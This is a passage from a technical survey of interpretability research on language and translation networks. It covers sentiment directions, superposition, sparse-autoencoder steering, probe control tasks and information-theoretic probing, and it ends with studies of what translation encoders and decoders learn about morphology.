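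They also added one word to the end of each test review. Adding "Wonderful" reduced accuracy on the Stanford sentences from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, about the same as guessing. One extra word barely affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30 per cent. The classifier was far more accurate on the altered reviews when it used each unit's average over the whole review instead of its final value (89.13 per cent on the Stanford sentences with "Wonderful" added). This supports Radford's suspicion that the end of a text has too much influence, and it suggests that the final state reflects the latest words more than the review as a whole.

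### Why later researchers look for directions

Radford and colleagues thought the LSTM's separate gates for each cell might explain why one unit came to stand for sentiment. A transformer's central vector, the residual stream, has no such gates. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, multiplying by weight matrices at both steps. Rotating all the vectors and adjusting the matrices to compensate would change the value of every unit but leave the model's output the same, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one unit.

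Another reason is that a language model has to represent far more concepts than it has units. The superposition hypothesis, which researchers usually trace to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that networks represent each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many units, and use more directions than there are units. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other a little.

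Three concepts can share two units this way:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The check for a concept multiplies the current values by its row and adds the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C give −0.5. Setting negative results to zero leaves the right answer. If A and B are both present, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give 0.5 while C gives −1. The scheme still works, though the signal is weaker. With all three present, the values cancel and every check gives zero. Superposition is therefore practical only when few of the concepts occur at once. Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find the kind of mixed meaning that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

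### Sentiment as a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available transformers. They put positive or negative adjectives into a template about a film and recorded the vector at the adjective. One way to get a direction from such data is to subtract the average vector for the negative words from the average for the positive ones. A more elaborate method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction so that swapping the positions of a positive and a negative input along it changes the output as much as possible.

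Five methods gave similar directions in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. None of the directions was concentrated in a few units.

Tigges and colleagues used the Stanford sentences again for their causal tests, this time with controls. They kept only the sentences that a Pythia model had classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction at every word and layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored information about the preceding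 words there. OpenAI's unit had behaved similarly, shifting at the ends of sentences.

The method for choosing the direction made a large difference in a second test. In a smaller Pythia model, exchanging the positions of positive and negative phrases along the trained direction reversed 53.5 per cent of the verdicts. Doing the same along the simple difference of averages reversed 17.4 per cent, and along a random direction 0.6 per cent. The trained direction may be the better estimate, or it may have picked up a way of changing the output that the model does not normally use. Tigges and colleagues warn that the training method can overfit.

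*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A model's state has three numbers, and its output is the second plus the third. Input P produces the state (2, 0, 1) and input Q produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The difference comes entirely from the third number. If a researcher copies P's position along the direction (1, 1, 0) into Q, Q's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, as if the researcher had found the cause. But the copied signal came from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and took effect through the second, which is zero for both inputs. Removing the direction from P can mislead in the same way, because it changes the state to (1, −1, 1) and lowers the output to 0. The same caution applies to any overwritten unit or direction, including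 OpenAI's. A change in the output shows how the model responds to the altered state, but the unaltered model may produce its output in another way.

### Sparse autoencoders

Tigges and colleagues started from a concept and looked for its direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that finds a large set of directions first, without labels, and leaves the naming until later. It takes a vector x from inside the language model, computes a much longer vector z of feature values, and tries to rebuild x from them:

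z = s(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrices E and D and the vectors b and c come from training, and the function s sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The penalty is again L1, but it applies to the feature values instead of a classifier's weights. Early versions used it, according to *LangFIR* (2026); some later ones keep only the K largest values. If superposition is right, a given text involves few of the concepts a model can represent, so a sparse description is a reasonable way to separate them.

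Researchers cannot easily check whether training recovers the right features in a language model, because nobody has the correct list. They can check on artificial data built from known features. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, report one such experiment with 128 features. Training recovered 98.4 per cent of them when each description could use 20 features, but only 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. They also cite work in which autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on trained and randomized language models, so a good score does not prove that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

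To steer a model with a feature, a researcher changes the feature's value from z to a chosen value α by adding (α − z)d to the original vector x, where d is the feature's direction. This leaves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct unchanged. OpenAI did the same with its sentiment unit, but changed the value of a single unit instead of moving the vector along a direction.

### Steering compared with simple baselines

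Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the kind of measurement that was missing from OpenAI's samples. They tried to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models write about each of 500 concepts at each of four layers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that merely repeats the concept scores zero.

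Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. A difference of averages, computed from labelled examples like Tigges's, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Features chosen using labelled data were much better at detecting a concept in text than those chosen by their existing labels, scoring 0.917 against 0.695 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. They were slightly worse at steering, however, so a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily produce it.

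The labels were part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged. A language model had written them after examining the text that activated each feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead chose features by their effect on the model's output. They amplified a feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with its direction became more probable. One feature that responded strongly to "primary" failed this test, and amplifying it made the model repeat "school". Another feature had no such link to its input, but amplifying it made the model write coherently about hair.

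| Method, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, after the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

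The improvement is real, but the filter explains only part of it. At layer 31, most of the improvement was there before filtering, so that part must come from other differences in the set-up. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the figures for the other methods cover the full set of concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several sites, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Dropping Arad's test of a feature's effect made little difference, which suggests that better labels were enough. But they kept only the 50 best matches between feature and tag, so their results show what well-chosen features can do and are weak evidence about typical ones. They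 describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a product.

Simple directions still outperform autoencoders in some comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 test of steering a model into a chosen language, in which a difference of averages scored 84.5 in the model's own vectors and 42.3 in autoencoder features. The two methods worked at different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. For a concept known in advance, such as sentiment, they advise trying a simple direction first and keeping autoencoders for finding unanticipated concepts.

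They also report that a sentiment result can depend on the wording of the prompt. The same intervention in a small Gemma model improved its score on film-review sentences by 37.19 points with one prompt and by 2.96 with another. The effect of overwriting OpenAI's unit might have varied just as much if anyone had measured it with several openings.

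## What a sentence vector keeps: length, words and word order

Karpathy's group and OpenAI's researchers reported properties they had noticed in single units. Researchers train a probe, also known as a diagnostic classifier, on the whole vector to test whether it holds a property they chose in advance, which may be spread over hundreds of units. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used probes to test for three elementary properties of a sentence: its length, its words and their order.

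At the time, many people trained an encoder and a decoder on unlabelled text, threw away the decoder, and used the encoder's vectors as input to other systems. They compared encoders by how well those systems performed, which gave little idea of what the vectors contained.

### The recipe and the three tasks

A researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs sentences through it and records a vector for each. She then trains a probe on some of the vectors to predict a property of the sentence, such as its length, and tests it on the rest. If the probe does much better than guessing, the vectors hold information about the property in a form the probe can extract. A failure is harder to interpret, because another kind of probe might have succeeded. Adi and colleagues took a failure to mean only that the vector doesn't hold the property in a useful form.

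The researchers tested three kinds of sentence vector. The simplest is the average of the vectors of the sentence's words. The second comes from an LSTM autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce the sentence they receive. The encoder's final output is the sentence vector. The researchers built these first two kinds in five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 numbers, using a million Wikipedia sentences. The third kind comes from skip-thought, an encoder that another group had trained to predict the sentences before and after the current one. Its vectors have 4,800 numbers.

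The probe was a small network with one hidden layer, trained on examples from 150,000 sentences and tested on examples from another 25,000. All the sentences came from the text used to train the averages and autoencoders. The researchers chose this text to test the vectors at their best, but it makes the results weaker evidence about unfamiliar text.

For length, the probe had to predict which of eight ranges the sentence fell into, from 5–8 words up to 34–70. For word content, it received the sentence vector and one word's vector, and had to predict whether the sentence contained that word. The researchers chose absent words only from those that counted as present for some other sentence. If they had used the whole vocabulary, the probe could have learnt that certain words are usually absent and predicted the answer without using the sentence vector. For order, the probe received the sentence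 vector and two of the sentence's words, and had to predict which came first.

| Sentence vector | Length (%) | Word content (%) | Word order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.1 | 50 | 50 |
| Average of word vectors | 45 to 65 | best at 300 numbers | 70 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 82 to 87, given enough numbers | best at 750 numbers | up to 91 |
| Skip-thought | 82.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |

The benefit of larger vectors depended on the task. The autoencoder's accuracy on length hardly changed above 300 numbers, and its accuracy on word order improved little above 500. On word content, averaged word vectors beat the autoencoder by a wide margin at 100 and 300 numbers, but their accuracy fell sharply at larger sizes. Averaging has an advantage in this task because the sentence vector is made from the same word vectors that the probe receives.

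When the autoencoder's vectors grew from 750 to 1,000 numbers, its accuracy on word content fell, although its decoder became better at reproducing sentences, as measured by BLEU. Adi and colleagues suspected that the larger decoder had become so good at guessing likely words that the encoder no longer had to store them all in the vector. A good score on the network's own task is therefore an unreliable guide to what its vectors contain.

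### How an average can predict order and length

Averaging word vectors discards their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. Yet the probe got the order of two words right 70 per cent of the time.

To find out how the probe succeeded, Adi and colleagues trained it on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points, so nearly all the success came from general patterns of English word order. Given "although" and "slept", for instance, a reader can guess that "although" came first without seeing the sentence. With the autoencoder, however, removing the sentence vector caused a large drop in accuracy, so its vectors do hold information about word order.

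The remaining 3 points may come from the other words in the sentence. Suppose the two words are "cat" and "mouse". If the sentence also contains "chased", "cat" probably comes first, but if it contains both "chased" and "by", "mouse" probably does. The average reflects the presence of "by", so the probe can predict the order from that even if the average doesn't encode order.

Probes also predicted sentence length from the averages far better than guessing, probably because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The average of n unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.41 for six words and 0.14 for fifty. Real word vectors are related, so they cancel less, but longer sentences should still tend to have shorter averages. A vector's length depends on the squares of its numbers, which a probe with a hidden layer can approximate but a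 purely linear probe cannot. What a vector appears to encode therefore depends partly on the probe.

### Scrambled sentences

Adi and colleagues then shuffled the words of every sentence, ran the shuffled sentences through the same frozen encoders, and repeated the tests. The average of a sentence's word vectors doesn't depend on their order, so its results for length and word content did not change. Its accuracy on word order fell to chance, as expected if the earlier 70 per cent came from regularities in English word order.

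The autoencoder did about as well on scrambled sentences as on real ones in all three tasks, with a small drop on word order. Although it was trained only on real sentences, its encoder evidently records almost any sequence of familiar words. The decoder did much worse on scrambled sentences. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, its BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2. The vector still held enough information for a probe to tell which of two words came first, but the decoder could no longer reconstruct most of the sentence. Reproducing a whole sentence is harder than choosing between two orders, so this contrast exaggerates how much of the vector's information the decoder fails to use.

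Skip-thought depended more on normal word order. Scrambling the words lowered its accuracy from 82.1 to 68.2 per cent on length and from 81.1 to 76.5 per cent on order.

### Networks with random weights

The test with two words and no sentence exposed a problem that affects all probes. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so high accuracy might reflect what it learnt from the labels rather than anything the network computed. For example, a sentence could be represented by the one-hot vectors of its words, one after another. This representation contains no analysis of grammar, but a large enough probe could learn to label nouns and verbs from it.

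One remedy is to compare the trained network with an untrained one. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed both untrained LSTMs with random weights and LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation. The probes predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its "supertag", one of 1,327 finer labels that describe how the word can combine with others in the sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for the first layer of each network, with probes trained on all the labelled sentences or on 1 per cent of them.

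| | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Language model, trained in both directions | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the language model was 6.8 points better at tagging parts of speech than the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. The untrained LSTM was 3.8 points better than the rule, and even did better than LSTMs trained as autoencoders. With 1 per cent of the data, however, the untrained LSTM scored 20 points lower than the language model and did worse than the simple rule.

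Random weights scramble the preceding words, but they rarely turn two different contexts into the same vector, so much of the information survives. An older technique called reservoir computing relies on this. It leaves a recurrent network's weights random and trains only the classifier that reads the network's states. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a probe trained on many examples recovers the neighbouring words from the vector and memorises which tags go with which combinations. A few examples don't cover enough combinations for this to work.

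The researchers checked this by training probes to identify a nearby word from the hidden state. The untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one, so the trained networks had kept less information about the exact words nearby. Yet the best trained networks were much better for tagging, so their advantage can't come from memorised neighbours alone. This is good evidence that training had organised the information in a way that corresponds to grammar.

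### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and replaced the labels. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary draws a part-of-speech tag at random and keeps it. If "cat" draws "verb", then every "cat" counts as a verb, both in the probe's training text and in the test text. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by working out which word the vector stands for and remembering that word's arbitrary tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as

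selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers that run over the sentence in both directions. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was a tenth of a point more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could learn almost any assignment of tags to words.

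Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. The usual way to limit a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this did not reliably raise selectivity.

However, simple probes can miss information. Among the probes tuned for selectivity, the most accurate on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, had two hidden layers and scored 92.8 per cent. The tuned probe without hidden layers was more selective but scored 91.0 per cent. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that simpler probes cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

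They also used selectivity to compare layers:

| Vectors, linear probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM over ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on random weights. But it is less able to identify individual words from the second layer, so it probably relies more on information about parts of speech that the network itself has built up.

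The same table shows that scores on random labels depend on the vectors as well as the probe. All three rows use the same kind of probe, yet its score on random tags varies by more than 10 points. That difference must come from the vectors, some of which make the word easier to identify than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem with a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had indicated the opposite.

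### Measuring a probe's power instead of limiting it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the search for a suitably weak probe. If the question is how much information a representation R holds about a property T, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(T | R) is unknown, but a probe's average loss is never below it, so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the vector's information about the property.

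Suppose a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, which is one bit of uncertainty. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, so the vector holds at least 0.85 bits of information about the word's part of speech. If a larger probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, that minimum rises to 0.99 bits. The vector hasn't changed, but the larger probe gives a better estimate of the information in it. On this view, there is no difference between reading the representation and learning the task, and a researcher should use the best probe available.

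Pimentel and colleagues recognized that their argument makes the amount of information a poor measure of what a network has achieved. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and if different sentences always get different vectors, none is lost either. BERT's vectors for a whole sentence then hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. The researchers instead proposed measuring how much information BERT's vectors add to what the word alone provides. For parts of speech, they estimated a gain in only five of eleven languages, largely because most words are not very ambiguous, so the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech.

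What training can change is how easily a probe gets the information out. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this as the length of a message. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1 per cent without any compression, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per tag. Both then train the same probe on those tags. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion, so that a tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags:

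total length = n₁ log₂ 45 − Σ log₂ p(tag | vector)

Here n₁ is the number of tags in the first portion, and the sum runs over all the later portions. If the vectors make the tags easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message is short. If the probe needs most of the data before it predicts well, the message is long, even if the final accuracy is just as high.

They tried this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers:

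| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Message, real tags (kilobits) | Message, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, which carry no context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the rest of the sentence. The message was still much longer for the random tags, because the probe had to learn them word by word. In the first layer, encoding the real tags took about a tenth of a bit per word, and encoding the random ones took more than half a bit.

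Message length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. In a second experiment on parts of speech, the first layer of trained ELMo scored 97.8 per cent for accuracy and a version with random weights scored 95.7, but the message for the random version was one and a half times as long. Message length was also less sensitive to the design of the probe. When Voita and Titov tried ten designs on the word vectors, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion about real and random tags in eight of them, and message length in none. This is probably the best answer to the dispute over complexity, since researchers can still use a powerful probe, but the message grows longer if the probe needs many examples to learn the task.

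### Checking probes of large language models

Researchers who probed large language models in 2025 and 2026 still used random labels, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, which a probe could learn in training and use again in the test, but many recent studies randomise the labels of individual examples instead. Nothing a probe learns from these labels helps with new examples, so even a very powerful probe should score near chance. A low score can rule out some errors, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it is little evidence that the probe is weak enough.

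*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used shuffled labels in this way to support its probes of a model that handles images and text. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each multiple-choice question in a visual test a random answer from A to D. Probes of the state from which the model produces its answer were more than 25 points more accurate on the real answers than on the random ones. The gap was under 10 points at a position where the model feeds an intermediate vector back into itself. Comparing the two positions is useful, but subtracting the control score here does little more than subtract chance accuracy.

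A control is more informative when it imitates a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions. Such a probe might recognise only the position and predict from the success rate there. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the success rate but broke any link between the labels and individual states. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

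*Refit the Probe* (2026) controlled for position by giving each sequence the full set of labels from another sequence. On a task with nested brackets, the control probe was right about 24 per cent of the time, which is what position alone allows, while the real probe was right 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also repeated one of their analyses with a hidden-layer probe. It scored slightly higher than the linear probe on some models and generally lower on others, which did not change their conclusion. Reporting both kinds of probe is an easy precaution when nobody knows how complex a probe should be.

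*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) included a control that used only the words of the scenario the model had read, much as Adi's group had tried two words without the sentence. The real probes beat this control in most layers of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The paper does not report this result for its two smaller models, so the wording of the scenarios may account for much of the probes' accuracy in those models.

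Some probes are differences of averages, as in the work on sentiment directions, so they have no classifier to restrain. Researchers score new texts by their position along these directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that work on these directions has not adopted control tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, tests whether a direction can separate evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, and uses random directions as a control in six models. The real directions scored 0.7 or more, and the random ones scored about 0.5 at every layer.

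The average of 0.5 was to be expected, because random directions average 0.5 on any data, however easy the two groups are to separate. Each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and if one ranks the evaluation prompt higher in 80 per cent of pairs, the other does so in 20 per cent. The spread of the scores matters more, and here they stayed close to 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 0.7. The measure in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* accounts for this by dividing by the spread of the control scores. Even then, a direction could be separating the two groups by topic or style, and comparing it with random directions cannot rule that out.

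## What translation networks learn about grammar, and a finding that was reversed

Adi and colleagues probed one vector for a whole sentence. A translation network with attention keeps a hidden state for every word, so researchers can also probe what each state encodes about its word. Shi, Padhi and Knight did this in 2016 by predicting syntactic properties of English source sentences from a translation encoder's hidden vectors. But English words change little in form, whereas Arabic, Czech and German use prefixes and endings for much of what English expresses through word order and small words. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues studied what translation networks learn about such forms in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017).

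Morphology is the structure of words. A full morphological tag for the German "empfängt" ("receives") records that it is a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense and indicative mood. Languages whose words take many forms are hard for a translation network because most of the forms are rare. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, cite a study of the Czech word for "kneecap". Only one of its forms occurred in a collection of 50,000 sentences, and it took 50 million sentences to find them all.

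### Words and characters as input

The 2017 experiments used translated TED talks. Most of the networks translated into or out of English, and two translated Arabic into Hebrew and German. The encoder and decoder were two-layer LSTMs with 500 units per layer, connected by attention. The researchers trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech or full morphological tag from the encoder's state at that word. For Arabic, the probe chose among 42 parts of speech or 1,969 full tags. A linear probe scored lower but showed similar trends.

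They built the networks in two versions. The word version has a separate vector for each word in its vocabulary. The character version computes a word's vector from its letters by sliding detectors, each six characters wide, along the word. Training determines which letter sequences the detectors respond to. The table gives the accuracy of the part-of-speech probe on hand-annotated text.

| Translation | Words (%) | Characters (%) | BLEU, words | BLEU, characters |
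|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 80.31 | 93.66 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Arabic to Hebrew | 78.20 | 92.48 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| German to English | 87.68 | 94.57 | 29.6 | 30.4 |

Characters helped most with unfamiliar words, and the benefit shrank the more often a word had occurred in training. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew network, they raised accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words that had not occurred in training. The Arabic definite article is a prefix, "Al-", and certain endings mark the plural, so a network that processes characters can recognise a plural noun that was not in its training data. The word-based version often confused nouns that had the article with nouns that lacked it.

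The researchers also tested the probes on the TED talks themselves, with tags from an automatic tagger. Here the gap for Arabic-to-English was only about 6 points (89.62 against 95.35 per cent), probably because most of these words had appeared in the network's training data. The later comparison of encoder and decoder also uses automatic tags, because no hand-annotated translations were available.

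### Structure in the lower layers, meaning in the higher ones

Belinkov and colleagues then compared the encoder's layers. "Layer 0" is the word's vector before the LSTM has processed any context. The figures show the percentage of part-of-speech tags that were correct in networks that translate into English.

| Source and input | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, words | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
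| German, characters | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| French, words | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| French, characters | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Czech, words | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Czech, characters | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

The gain from layer 0 to layer 1 is easy to explain, because a word vector is the same in every sentence, while the state in layer 1 also reflects the preceding words, which help to distinguish a noun from a verb. Layer 2 was usually slightly less accurate than layer 1. The paper calls this pattern consistent, but layer 2 was 1.5 points better in Czech with character input, and the difference was a tenth of a point in German with word input.

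Translation, however, improved with depth. Two-layer Arabic-to-Hebrew networks scored 1.11 BLEU points higher than one-layer networks when the input was words, and 0.56 points higher when it was characters. The researchers suggested that the lower layer mainly captures the structure of words and the higher one their meaning. These experiments did not measure meaning, so they could not test the claim about the higher layer.

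Later in 2017, some of the same researchers used new probes to predict 66 "semantic tags", which separate words that share a part of speech but differ in function. "Herself" is a pronoun in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", but its semantic tag differs. The difference matters for translation, since Spanish uses "se" in the first sentence and "misma" in the second. Commas also get different tags, depending on whether they join alternatives, join items in a list or introduce an explanatory phrase. *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, Belinkov's doctoral thesis (2018), gives an extended account of this work.

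These networks had four layers and translated English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese after training on two million sentences from United Nations documents. The table gives the average accuracy over the five languages.

| Encoder and tags | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, parts of speech | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
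| Left to right, semantic tags | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Both directions, parts of speech | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Both directions, semantic tags | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Accuracy on parts of speech peaked at layer 1 and accuracy on semantic tags peaked at layer 4, the top layer, as the hypothesis predicted. But layers 1 and 4 never differed by more than 0.6 points. For the left-to-right encoders, the improvement in semantic tags was small but statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. With Spanish and French as targets, even accuracy on parts of speech was highest at layer 4.

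Letting the encoder read in both directions raised accuracy on semantic tags by 3 to 4 points, several times the gain from the extra layers. This makes sense for commas, because a comma's function often depends on the words after it, which a left-to-right encoder has not reached yet.

A simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag got 91.95 per cent of parts of speech right, as many as the left-to-right encoders. The encoders' scores are therefore little evidence that they had learned anything about parts of speech beyond what can be guessed from the word itself. On semantic tags, the rule got 82.00 per cent right, about 6 points below the encoders.

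Some kinds of tag benefited from depth more than others. Layer 4 did better than layer 1 on links between clauses, quantifiers and comparatives, but worse on a group that includes "must", "may" and "not". Belinkov suggests that a probe can memorise the words in this group, because there are few of them and most have only one use.

He also gave a probe the vectors of two words known to be related and had it predict the type of relation, for instance whether one was the subject or the object of the other. Higher layers did better here too, and their advantage was larger when the words were further apart. This effect of distance is good evidence for the ordering, because it is hard to explain by the probe memorising individual words. The 2019 paper describes the pattern as a hierarchy, with local properties in the lower layers and meaning and long-range relations in the higher ones. "Hierarchy"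 is a strong word for the tagging results at least, because every layer of the LSTM held most of the information about both kinds of tag, and depth only slightly changed how easily a probe could extract it.

### The effect of the target language

Belinkov and colleagues trained networks to translate the same Arabic sentences into different languages. The encoder's states were best for tagging when the target was English, next best for German and worst for Hebrew. Because Hebrew has a system of word forms similar to Arabic's, one might have expected a network to learn more about Arabic morphology when translating into Hebrew than into English.

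Their tentative explanation was that translating into English is easier, so those networks were simply better. A high BLEU score was not enough, though. They also trained autoencoders, which reproduced the source sentences almost perfectly, but whose states were the worst for tagging:

| Source | Into English (%) | Into Arabic (%) | Autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.5 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
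| Czech | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.8 |

In the thesis, an English autoencoder with four layers reached a BLEU score of 96.6, but a probe of its top layer predicted 82.1 per cent of semantic tags correctly, no more than the most-frequent-tag rule. An autoencoder can succeed by recording just the words and their order, but a translation network often needs more information, since the right French word for "walk" depends on whether it is a noun or a verb.

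The difference between target languages largely disappeared with more data. When Belinkov trained networks on 200,000 sentences, about as many as in the German TED talks, accuracy on English parts of speech at layer 4 ranged from 87.4 per cent for Chinese to 90.0 for Spanish. With two million sentences, four of the five target languages were between 92.0 and 92.5, and Chinese was at 90.5. The autoencoder was clearly worse at both sizes. So the advantage of translating into English seems mostly limited to networks with little training data, while translating is better than copying more generally.

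### A decoder that seemed to know little grammar

The decoder has to produce the right word forms, so it seems to need morphology at least as much as the encoder does. The researchers fed it the correct translation one word at a time, recorded its states, and trained a probe to predict the translated words' tags from those states.

In the version of the paper that Belinkov and colleagues presented at a conference in the summer of 2017, a probe of the Arabic-to-English encoder tagged 89.62 per cent of Arabic words correctly, but a probe of the English-to-Arabic decoder tagged only 43.93 per cent correctly. Poor translation could not fully explain the gap. The French-to-English network had a BLEU score of 37.8, the highest of the word-based networks, yet a probe of its decoder identified the part of speech of only 54.26 per cent of English words. Always choosing the most common tag would have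 scored about 20 per cent. They concluded that the decoder "learns very little about word structure".

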